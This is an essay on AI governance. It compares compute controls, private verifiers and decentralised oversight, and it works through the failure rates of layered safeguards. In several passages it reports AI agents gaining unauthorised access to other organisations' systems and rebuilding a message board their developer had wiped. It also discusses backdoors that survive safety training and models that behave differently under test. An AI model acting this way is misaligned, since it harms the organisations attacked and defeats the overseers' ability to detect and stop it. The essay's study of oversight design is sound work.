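Suppose that a large developer trains a model that can break into most computer networks, and uses it for research without releasing it. Even the developer can be slow to notice a problem, as OpenAI was with its own agents in mid-2026. According to a United Nations scientific panel's account, cited in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

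A compute regulator would know about the training run in advance and could refuse permission, but it would know very little after training. Chip counts don't show whether a cluster is serving customers or running agents for the company's own researchers, and a rule that applies at release never takes effect if the company releases nothing. The regulator could order the data centre to shut down within hours, but that might also cut off thousands of businesses that use the company's harmless models.

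Verifiers working inside the company would have the best chance of noticing, because they can read transcripts and question staff. They could warn the company's leaders within days but could not make them stop. The company would pay for the verifiers, and the public would bear the risk if the company's leaders ignored their warnings.

Under decentralised governance, the first outsider to notice would probably be a whistleblower or a victim. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. That is quick for a lawsuit but far too slow to stop a model that is attacking other companies. Publicity worked faster. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations'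 systems.

### Foreign open weights slightly behind the frontier

Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a model that is a few months behind the best closed models. Everyone notices the same day, and within days there are too many copies to recall.

Compute governance has to work before the model is released. Export controls might have delayed the training run or made it more expensive, but a domestic regulator had no power to forbid it. After the release, the regulator could tell cloud companies not to run the model for large customers. This would hinder an attacker who needs thousands of chips, but not one who needs eight.

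Private verifiers can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, so it is easier to examine than a closed one. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. An insurer could refuse to cover businesses that use the model, though this would affect hospitals and banks much more than criminals.

Decentralised governance does best here, because many researchers can look for dangers at the same time and each organisation can repair its own systems. Defenders also have several months' warning if closed models had the same abilities first. But defenders bear most of the cost, and the organisations with the least money are likely to finish their repairs last.

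### Training on many small sites in several countries

Suppose contributors in several countries each provide a site with 500 H100 chips to train one model. Running at 40% of peak speed, 32 of these sites could perform 10^26 operations in six months if they lost no time exchanging data. Each site would draw less than a megawatt of power. This case is worth planning for but still hypothetical, as known decentralised runs have been much smaller and less efficient.

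A compute regulator might not detect any of this. America's November 2026 cloud rule applies at roughly 760 H100s, and each site has fewer chips than that. The rule counts linked sites together, but someone first has to discover the link. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, but the method works only on chips the auditor can reach, and using it on every small cluster would burden universities and ordinary businesses. Belfield concedes that advances in distributed training would weaken the case for his proposals.

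An organiser that wanted to sell the finished model might hire a private verifier to reassure customers. The verifier could inspect the training code and test partly trained versions. An organiser without customers would have no reason to hire a verifier.

Independent researchers would probably notice an open project, since it has to advertise for contributors. A closed group of companies could stay hidden much longer. Once a project was discovered, each government could stop the sites on its own territory, but training could continue elsewhere. If governments closed 10 of the 32 sites and the software tolerated the loss, a six-month run would take about nine months. Stopping the run completely would require either agreement among all the countries involved or a single organiser whom one of them could arrest.

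### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the last case, the danger comes instead from a government that uses its powers to punish a developer it dislikes. The closest real example is the dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Judges disagree about whether the government was punishing Anthropic.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It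 thought that Claude was too unreliable to run weapons by itself and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. He also mentioned using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

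Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon issued the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes.

The government mainly argued that soldiers cannot depend on a supplier that might refuse them at a critical moment. In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Michael also complained of the company's growing hostility in the press, and wrote that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more careful version of the argument, which is a sensible reason for the government to buy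 from someone else. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether its product will work when needed.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not reach or switch off a model the Pentagon had already deployed. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because the day after the designation Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

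On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the designation under the other statute. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to exclude Claude. They noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users requested, and that a dispute over one overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. They also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions about AI regulation.

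The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The law before the appeals court refers to "any person" and includes manipulation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority decided that manipulation needs no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought a supplier that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the kind of danger Congress had in mind, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for any technology company that sells to the military.

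Both courts accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic looks much more like punishment, and Lin found that the statute before her did not authorize Hegseth to impose it.

Lin's ruling did not cancel the other designation. The government had argued that the two were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably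 grant it. Since 2018 that court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases.

### The same hostility under each model

A government can hurt an AI company without controlling chips, as the Pentagon did with procurement law, but compute governance would give it much more power over the company. Anthropic was excluded from government contracts but could still train new models and sell them to everyone else. If it had needed a regulator's approval before each training run, the regulator could have stopped its main business.

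Such a regulator could also act quietly. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, and Lin relied on their words as evidence of retaliation. An official who left an application unanswered would give a judge much less evidence. A developer delayed by six months would probably lose its place at the frontier.

Private verifiers could testify that a product is sound, but Anthropic already had evidence of that kind. Claude had passed government security reviews, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before using it. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust", which a technical certificate cannot fix. Verifiers that need a government licence might also hesitate to defend a company the government has attacked.

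Decentralised governance protected Anthropic best, though slowly and incompletely. Federal agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order. Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government, in late March, but the final ruling did not come until August. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation it was reviewing, although Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. On 11 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

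Other parts of the government behaved differently. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it, according to news reports Lin cited. A company with many possible customers, inside and outside government, is harder for one hostile official to ruin.

The table compares the models across all four cases.

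| Model | What it sees | What it can compel | Main failure | Who bears the cost | What would make it fail suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute governance | Chip sales, large clusters and large cloud customers | A halt to training, or loss of access to chips | It cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one | Chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers; importing countries | A method that makes scattered or cheap training good enough, or a hostile government taking over the controls |
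| Private governance | Records, tests and staff, as far as the developer allows | Loss of a certificate, insurance or legal protection | Verifiers can warn but not stop, and may favour clients | Developers pay the fees; the public bears the risk of a lenient report | A flaw in a test that every verifier uses, or a leading developer ending access |
| Decentralised governance | Whatever whistleblowers, victims, researchers and local laws reveal | Fines, pauses and court orders within each territory | It often acts after the harm | Developers that answer to many bodies; organisations that must defend themselves | One irreversible release, or a national law that removes the other bodies' powers |

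### How advocates of a single model would answer

Belfield would say that the open-weight and scattered-site cases expose a lack of international rules, not a weakness in compute governance. He proposes an International AI Agency to check countries' safety regimes, as nuclear inspectors check reactors. Only countries that complied could import advanced chips, so a foreign developer would face oversight before it had any weights to publish.

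Belfield also expected small sites to fall behind. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he wrote in 2024 that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, which no group of volunteers could supply. This is a strong argument about models at the frontier, but it does not cover a given dangerous ability that takes less compute to reach each year, or a country that makes its own chips.

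On abuse by a government, a defender of compute governance could point to Belfield's idea of a joint project between the United States and its allies. If several governments had to agree before one of them could cut off a developer, a quarrel with a single minister would matter less. But the allies would have to be willing to block the United States, which would be difficult for countries that depend on it for chips.

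Supporters of private governance would reply that stopping a model helps only if the model is dangerous, and that only specialists can tell which ones are. They could add that private supervision can acquire real power. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the New York clearing house, through which banks supervised one another before the United States had a central bank. It examined members when rumours spread, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion hurt because a bank needed the others to settle its payments. AI developers do not need each other in that way, so an expelled one could carry on much as before unless customers, insurers or cloud providers also refused to deal with it.

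Private bodies might also protect developers from political pressure. Ball and Fathom, who both support private verification, joined a brief backing Anthropic in the appeals court. The protection would work if courts required the government to accept a verifier's findings unless it had contrary evidence, but a government that licenses verifiers can also threaten to revoke their licences.

Advocates of decentralised governance would say that a central authority strong enough to control AI is one of the greatest dangers, and that the Pentagon dispute shows why. They would also point out that nobody can reliably prevent open-weight releases or training at hidden sites, so money spent on defences will do more good than money spent on controls. This argument is persuasive for software attacks, which defenders can often block, but much less so for a company whose secret model could cause an irreversible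 disaster before any court has heard of the model.

### Who holds a veto

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still helps. They argue that nobody has all of these powers over frontier AI. Companies build the models and decide what to do with them. Outside evaluators can examine the models and warn the public. Investors could refuse to pay for reckless projects but usually reward speed. Governments can regulate only within their borders.

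A company's executives can stop a project, but they face great financial pressure not to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop a project. A court can still order a company to stop, but a judge needs a plaintiff, evidence and time.

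As a remedy, they propose an independent supervisor inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, whom the chief executive could not dismiss. The supervisor could block a training run above a stated amount of compute, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. Laboratories would first agree to this by contract, and the power would take effect only after a set number had signed, so that the first to sign would not fall behind the rest. Legislation would follow, because a company facing an expensive stop could leave the contract or move the work abroad. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if their ideas are adopted.

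The Pentagon dispute was also about vetoes. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The day before, Amodei had publicly accepted that the Pentagon, not private firms, makes military decisions. A company that refuses to sell its product for one purpose has much less power than one that can stop a customer from acting, provided the customer can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. If only one company made a model good enough for an urgent task, its licence terms could come close to the veto he described.

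Different bodies can hold the vetoes over training, release and use. Compute governance gives a government an almost complete veto over training, and the government is tempted to add the other two because the same officials are already doing the monitoring. If the vetoes are kept separate, a regulator who blocks a release for safety reasons cannot also punish the developer by stopping its other work.

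### Five trade-offs

An official who can halt a dangerous training run within a day can abuse that power to halt a harmless one, and a court needs longer than a day to tell the two apart. Time limits on such orders reduce the damage. Anthropic had to persuade a court to block the February order against it. If the order had expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the government would have had to persuade a court to keep it in force. But too many limits can make officials timid. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record and review their decisions not to act.

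Expertise conflicts with independence mainly because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A common fund and salaries that let verifiers build long careers outside the companies can ease this, but verifiers will still depend on the companies to some extent. OpenAI's own engineers took two months to understand what its agents were doing, so an outsider with no contacts in the company would probably have needed longer.

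Speed and public accountability conflict much less than officials tend to claim. A regulator can announce in advance what will trigger a stop, as stock exchanges do when they suspend trading after prices fall by a set amount, though someone still has to define and measure the trigger. The regulator can also explain each decision soon after making it. In the Pentagon's case, Michael's memo was dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Waiting for the memo would have done little harm, since Hegseth's order let the Pentagon keep using Claude for up to six months.

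Fast development creates a harder version of this problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long a new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These figures don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. But they could show that a company is starting its next model before anyone has resolved the worrying findings about the last one.

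Secrecy and outside scrutiny conflict only in part. The public can learn that a decision exists, who made it and whether anyone objected, while a regulator or judge reads the evidence. Anthropic did not see the Pentagon's internal justification until it sued, and Judge Lin then found it thin. A judge can review evidence in this way without publishing a method for attacking networks. The public still has to trust the people who read the secret part, so more than one institution should be able to read it.

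Uniform rules limit policy experiments on some subjects but not others. Countries can try different tests and audit methods while using the same definition of a training run. A common definition matters most for a project that could put its sites wherever the rules are weakest. Uniformity and experimentation do conflict over irreversible decisions, because if one country tries allowing the release of dangerous weights, every other country has to live with the result.

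## Connecting the layers so that they do not fail together

None of the three models handled all four cases well, and each did best in a case where another did badly. One response is a layered regime, in which several governance models apply to the same developers and pass information to one another. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Compute, private and decentralised governance fail in different ways.
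2. Each can catch some of the others' failures.
3. Adding one does not weaken another.

If all three are true, the layers together will catch more dangers than any one alone. Engineers call this defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 10% and nine of them are useless. Their paper is about ways of training safe AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to institutions.

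### Testing the premises

The three governance models fail for largely unrelated reasons when the developer is a large company in a country with working courts. A compute regulator can miss a dangerous AI model that took little computing to train, a verifier can be too lenient with a client, and a court can act too late.

The three models' failures overlap much more when a foreign company publishes dangerous weights. All three depend on putting pressure on a developer within reach, so they all fail when there isn't one. In such cases, layering them adds little to the protection that defences already provide.

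One layer can catch another's failure only if the people running it learn of the problem in time and have the power to act. Suppose a developer tells its verifier about three large training runs, while chip records show enough computing for four. A regulator with both the developer's report and the chip records would notice the missing run, but a regulator or verifier with only one of them would not. A verifier who finds a dangerous ability in a small model can also warn the regulator that the compute threshold is too high. But these exchanges rarely happen by default, because verifiers sign confidentiality agreements and cloud companies protect their customers' records.

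The third premise is the weakest. A certificate that protects developers from lawsuits adds a verifier but weakens the courts. A national law that overrides state laws adds one regulator and may remove several. People also check less carefully when they think somebody else has already checked. In 2012 a fire at a garment factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people, three weeks after an Italian certification company had approved the factory based on a local subcontractor's inspections.

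As a made-up example, suppose a regulator misses 40% of dangers and courts miss 50%. If their failures are independent, 20% of dangers get past both. Adding a verifier that misses 30%, also independently, would cut this to 6%. But if the verifier's certificate blocks all lawsuits, the courts catch nothing, and if the regulator also becomes less careful and misses 70%, the three together miss 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 21%, slightly more than without the verifier.

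### Which instruments work together

Neil Gunningham, Peter Grabosky and Darren Sinclair studied such combinations in environmental policy for their 1998 book *Smart Regulation*. Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) summarise the results in a chapter of the same name. Some instruments strengthen each other in almost any setting. For example, the American 33/50 programme encouraged companies to release fewer toxic chemicals than the law allowed, while the legal limits still applied to companies that did not join. But if the law and a voluntary programme require the same thing, one of them is redundant.

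Other instruments interfere with each other. A carbon tax lets each company find its own cheapest way to cut emissions, but a rule requiring every company to install the same device removes that choice. A law that prescribes every AI test in detail could similarly leave verifiers little to compete on, when the main reason to have several is that they may invent better tests. A law that sets a minimum standard and allows any test that meets it would suit competing verifiers better.

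Gunningham and Sinclair also warn against "smorgasbordism", using every compatible instrument instead of the fewest needed. They complain that governments that adopted the language of smart regulation often chose a haphazard mix of tools for political reasons.

Before adding a layer, a legislature should list the powers it would take away from existing layers and leave as many of them in place as possible. For example, a court could treat a certificate as evidence of care but not as immunity from liability, and a national law could set a minimum that states may exceed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) partly follows this approach. It opposes blanket protection from liability but would cancel state laws on frontier safety once a federal framework exists.

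### Who acts first

The layers also need to act in a set order. In Ayres and Braithwaite's well-known theory of enforcement (*Responsive Regulation*, 1992), a regulator begins with persuasion. If the company keeps resisting, the regulator moves to a warning letter, then a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent loss of it. They drew these steps as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, because they expected most cases to end there.

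They argue that an agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air lacks a credible threat. It will almost never dare to use that power, so the station can safely ignore the agency over small matters. An agency that also has milder penalties can respond in proportion to each offence, and a company that stalls can expect a harsher penalty. The harshest penalty still matters because it makes cooperation more attractive at every lower level. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It was not possible to tell from the data whether those regulators achieved more than the others.

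Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government can move to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public body approves them and the state punishes violations. California comes close to this by penalising companies that break their published safety frameworks, but it doesn't require government approval of the frameworks first.

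The American nuclear industry shows how private and public layers of governance can work together. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. Gunningham and Sinclair describe how the institute tried education, peer pressure and nagging on plants that lagged behind. After five years of frustration, it turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute was better at everyday pressure, but it needed the commission's help because only the commission could threaten to close a plant.

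Five years is too long to wait if a company is about to publish a model that can design a pathogen. Gunningham and Sinclair themselves say that gradual escalation is wrong when there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophe, or when the regulator will get only one chance to influence a company. A regulator should therefore send a letter when an AI developer files a report late, but immediately order the developer to stop if it plans to release dangerous weights.

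A cooperative relationship between regulator and company also makes capture easier, which is why Ayres and Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to take part too. In *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without such third parties "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power". He later adapted the theory for poor countries that cannot confront a large corporation alone and need to recruit allies as they escalate. A small country facing a frontier AI company is in much the same position.

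Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it justified their professional freedom, and that scholars who focused on it neglected the moral questions in the original book. For AI, the theory can help an agency decide how to respond to a company that breaks a rule, but not how much risk the rule should allow.

### The intermediary's position

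Older accounts described regulation as a relationship between a regulator and a company. *Enriching the RIT framework*, by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, adds an intermediary between them, such as an auditor or a certifier. RIT stands for regulator, intermediary and target. The intermediary can bring skills that the regulator lacks, but it has its own goals, so the paper stresses how it is chosen and who chooses it.

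A verifier can favour its clients, and it can also persuade the regulator to require more of the services it sells. A regulator, in turn, can pressure a verifier to clear a company the government likes or to find fault with one it dislikes. A regulator that gets all its information from the verifier cannot tell when the verifier has started favouring its clients, so it needs other sources. Chip records and whistleblower reports are useful partly for this reason.

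### From chip records to a decision

A layered regime could connect the models in five steps. The deadlines here are illustrations.

1. Compute records trigger registration. A developer registers any planned training run above the threshold, while cloud providers and large data centres report customers whose use approaches it. The regulator compares the two lists and investigates runs that appear on only one.
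2. Registration triggers assessment. The developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Belfield takes this idea from nuclear power plants. A public body assigns a verifier, who tests the model during training, before major internal use and before release.
3. An adverse finding reaches a public authority. The verifier reports an immediate danger within 24 hours and other serious findings within 14 days. The developer receives the report at the same time and cannot edit it first.
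4. The authority decides. It can close the case, order repairs, or restrict training, internal use or release. It has to give reasons even if it does nothing, and an emergency restriction expires unless a court extends it.
5. Outsiders can challenge the decision. The developer can appeal, people who have suffered harm can sue, and the verifier can publish its main findings if the authority misses its deadline. Details that would help an attacker stay secret.

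This arrangement is weaker than a set of independent layers that back each other up, because each step in the chain depends on the others. If each of the five steps works 90% of the time, the chain works only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). A dangerous model below the compute threshold would also never enter the chain.

Each step therefore needs a second way to be triggered. A whistleblower, a serious incident or an alarming test by outside researchers should be able to trigger registration even if the chip records show nothing unusual. A state's attorney general could demand an assessment that the national regulator had forgotten. If these second routes prevented half of the failures, each step would work 95% of the time and the whole chain would work 77% of the time.

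A verifier can find a dangerous ability without knowing how many chips produced it, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) overstates the case when it argues that without checks on the hardware, the other layers rest on "an unverifiable foundation". If the other layers did depend on hardware checks, one flaw in the chip records could defeat them all, which would be a reason to worry about layering.

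### When a deadline passes

Every chain of this kind needs a rule for what happens when an official does not respond. Under OpenAI's plan, the most capable models would need to be evaluated by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. Department of Commerce, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

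This protects developers from a slow or underfunded agency, but it would also let a government stop the evaluations by cutting CAISI's budget. The opposite rule, under which nobody can release a model until the agency approves it, would let a hostile official punish a developer by not acting on its application.

A better rule would depend on what the verifier had found. If the verifier reported no serious danger, the developer could release the model once the deadline passed. If it reported one, the release would wait, and the developer could ask a court for a decision within days. The agency could then neither approve a dangerous model nor block a safe one by doing nothing, provided the verifier had done its job.

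### Chips that need several signatures

In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin proposes chips that need weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of which should have no ties to the military. This would combine compute control and dispersed authority in a single device. The rule would apply to industrial hardware, not consumer devices.

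Buterin considers armed forces the most likely cause of a catastrophe involving superintelligent AI, and points out that governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. An approval that works either for every chip or for none makes such an exemption very hard to grant. Rosenbacke and colleagues also write that defence and intelligence systems are the most likely to cause irreversible harm and the least likely to have a public record.

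The chips would run normally until somebody used the scheme, so it would place little burden on developers before then and may be easier to accept than an immediate pause. When employees of frontier companies called in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many of the signers did not want a pause.

The number of signatures matters a great deal. Suppose each body independently has a 2% chance each year of failing to sign by accident, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a budget dispute. Suppose also that each has a 60% chance of withholding its signature in a real emergency.

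| Rule | Chips stop by accident in a given year | Chips stop in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | 5.9% | 94% |
| Two signatures are enough | 0.1% | 65% |

Buterin's rule is much better at stopping dangerous AI but about fifty times as likely to shut down the world's AI data centres by mistake. A two-week grace period after a missed signature would prevent many of these accidental shutdowns, but it would also let a dangerous system run for two more weeks. The figures assume the three bodies are independent, which would be doubtful if the same few governments funded them all.

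The scheme would also require the signers to cut off banks, hospitals and every other developer to stop one reckless company. They would hesitate, and the company would know it. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the same problem in agencies with a single drastic penalty. Weekly signatures therefore suit only the top of a pyramid of penalties, for an emergency that affects everyone, with other penalties for single developers.

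*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a more flexible design called FlexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a processor that enforces rules inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The chip's owner could set the rules, or a group of states could agree on them. This would allow milder limits than a complete shutdown. But a group that can give different chips different rules can also single out a rival, which Buterin's design was meant to prevent.

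Others doubt that anyone would obey. A critic quoted by Coinlive called the idea naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. He also admitted that it would only buy time, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. Like other controls built into chips, such a lock would take years to come into wide use.

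### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner broke apart over Iowa, and the debris cut all three hydraulic systems. Each system was a backup for the others, but their pipes ran close together through the tail.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". For a rough idea, suppose three layers miss 30%, 40% and 50% of dangers. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the layers fail independently, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of dangers get past all three.

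Now suppose that one shared cause defeats all three layers 10% of the time, while each layer's overall miss rate stays the same. Out of 100 dangers, the shared cause hides 10 from everyone. The best layer misses 30 in total, so it misses 20 of the other 90, or 22%. The other two miss 33% and 44% of those 90. If these remaining failures are independent, all three layers miss about 3 of the 90, which makes 13 out of 100 altogether. In general, the joint miss rate is:

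P = c + (m₁ − c)(m₂ − c)(m₃ − c) / (1 − c)²

Here c is how often the shared cause occurs, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the layers' own miss rates. A fairly rare shared cause has more than doubled the number of dangers that get through. The formula also shows which improvements help most.

| Situation | Dangers that every layer misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 6% |
| Shared cause strikes 10% of the time | 13% |
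| Same, but the best layer misses 20% instead of 30% | 11.5% |
| Same, but with a fourth layer that misses 50% and has the same weakness | 11.3% |
| Same as the second row, but the shared cause strikes 5% of the time | 9.4% |
| Same as the second row, but with a fourth layer that misses 50% and is fully independent | 6.5% |

Halving the shared cause of failure helps more than cutting the best layer's miss rate by a third. The comparison slightly understates this advantage because it holds each layer's own miss rate fixed. Removing a cause of failure would normally lower those rates too, and the joint miss rate would then be about 8%.

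Extra layers with the same weakness can never bring the figure below 10%, but a mediocre layer without that weakness can. Even one that missed 80% of dangers would reduce the figure from 13% to 10.4%, which is better than adding the fourth layer that misses 50% but shares the weakness. Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion about AI safety research, where they would often favour a technique that fails more frequently but for different reasons.

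The model simplifies real failures. A shared cause may defeat two layers but not the third, and reducing it may cost far more than improving a test. The model is mainly useful as a reason for regulators to ask about shared causes before paying for another inspector.

### Where the layers are likely to fail together

Separate organisations can make the same mistakes without communicating. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment that again found substantial shared failure, this time among 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 different models.

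The same paper reports that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that an AI judge favours models similar to itself. Verifiers need AI to read thousands of long transcripts, so two verifiers using the same model might overlook the same warning sign. Each should record which models it used and repeat a sample of the work with an unrelated model.

Layers can also depend on the same tests and company data. A regulator, a verifier and an insurer might each conclude that a model is safe because of one test score that the developer supplied. To detect this kind of dependence, somebody has to trace every conclusion back to its original evidence and check which conclusions would still hold if that evidence were wrong.

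A more direct method is to plant flaws in models. Researchers can give a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when its prompt contains a particular trigger. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment in which several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove one. A public body could send altered and normal models to each layer without revealing which were which. With the miss rates above, about 6 of 100 planted flaws would get past every layer if the layers failed independently. If 13 got past every layer, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so good results would not prove that the layers were safe.

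A model that behaves differently when tested could cause every layer that relies on its behaviour to fail. Investigators can compare its behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, or remove details that might reveal a test. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. At least one layer should therefore use another kind of evidence, such as the model's internal workings or private interviews with the people who trained it.

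The small number of experts is another likely cause of the layers failing together. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. A wrong assumption at METR could therefore affect several apparently separate checks. A list of each body's funders and its staff's previous employers would show how much the bodies overlap. Hiring people from other fields, such as bank supervision or laboratory safety, would help even if they knew less about AI, because they would probably make different mistakes.

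Political pressure can affect regulators, licensed verifiers and government laboratories at the same time. For each layer, a designer should ask who appoints its head, sets its budget and renews its licence. If one ministry does all of this for three bodies, they function as a single layer whenever the ministry cares about the outcome. In the dispute over Claude, federal agencies began to comply on the day of the president's order, but judges could rule against him. This independence makes courts and foreign evaluators valuable even when they are slower than a national agency.

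Two of the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai list for technical safeguards also apply to institutions. One is unwillingness to accept a "safety tax", the money or performance that a company gives up to make a system safe. If safety requires large sacrifices during a race with competitors, developers, investors and governments may all want looser checks. The other is a sudden jump in ability, which could make the compute threshold, the verifiers' tests and the law obsolete at once. To prepare, regulators could rehearse with the organisations in every layer how each would respond if the next model were far more capable than expected.

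### The case against layering

Every extra layer costs money, and much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a small one. If assessments, reports and lawyers cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 10% of a $200 million one. Established companies might welcome such rules because they would keep out competitors.

Belfield expects the burden to be modest at the frontier, since a company that can pay for a huge training run can also pay for an assessment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a two-layer system for warning of industry-wide dangers, along with lighter duties for smaller developers and permission for them to try new products under supervision. These are sensible ways to protect small companies, but they don't help a mid-sized one that is about to catch up with the leaders and faces every duty at once. Phasing in the duties over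 a year or two, except for checks on abilities that could cause a catastrophe, would reduce this problem.

Delay can make people less safe as well as poorer. If four bodies each take 30 days and work one after another, a model waits 120 days for release. Defenders have only about three to seven months to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones, so a four-month wait could use up most or all of that time. The bodies could instead work at the same time, and trusted defenders could receive the model early.

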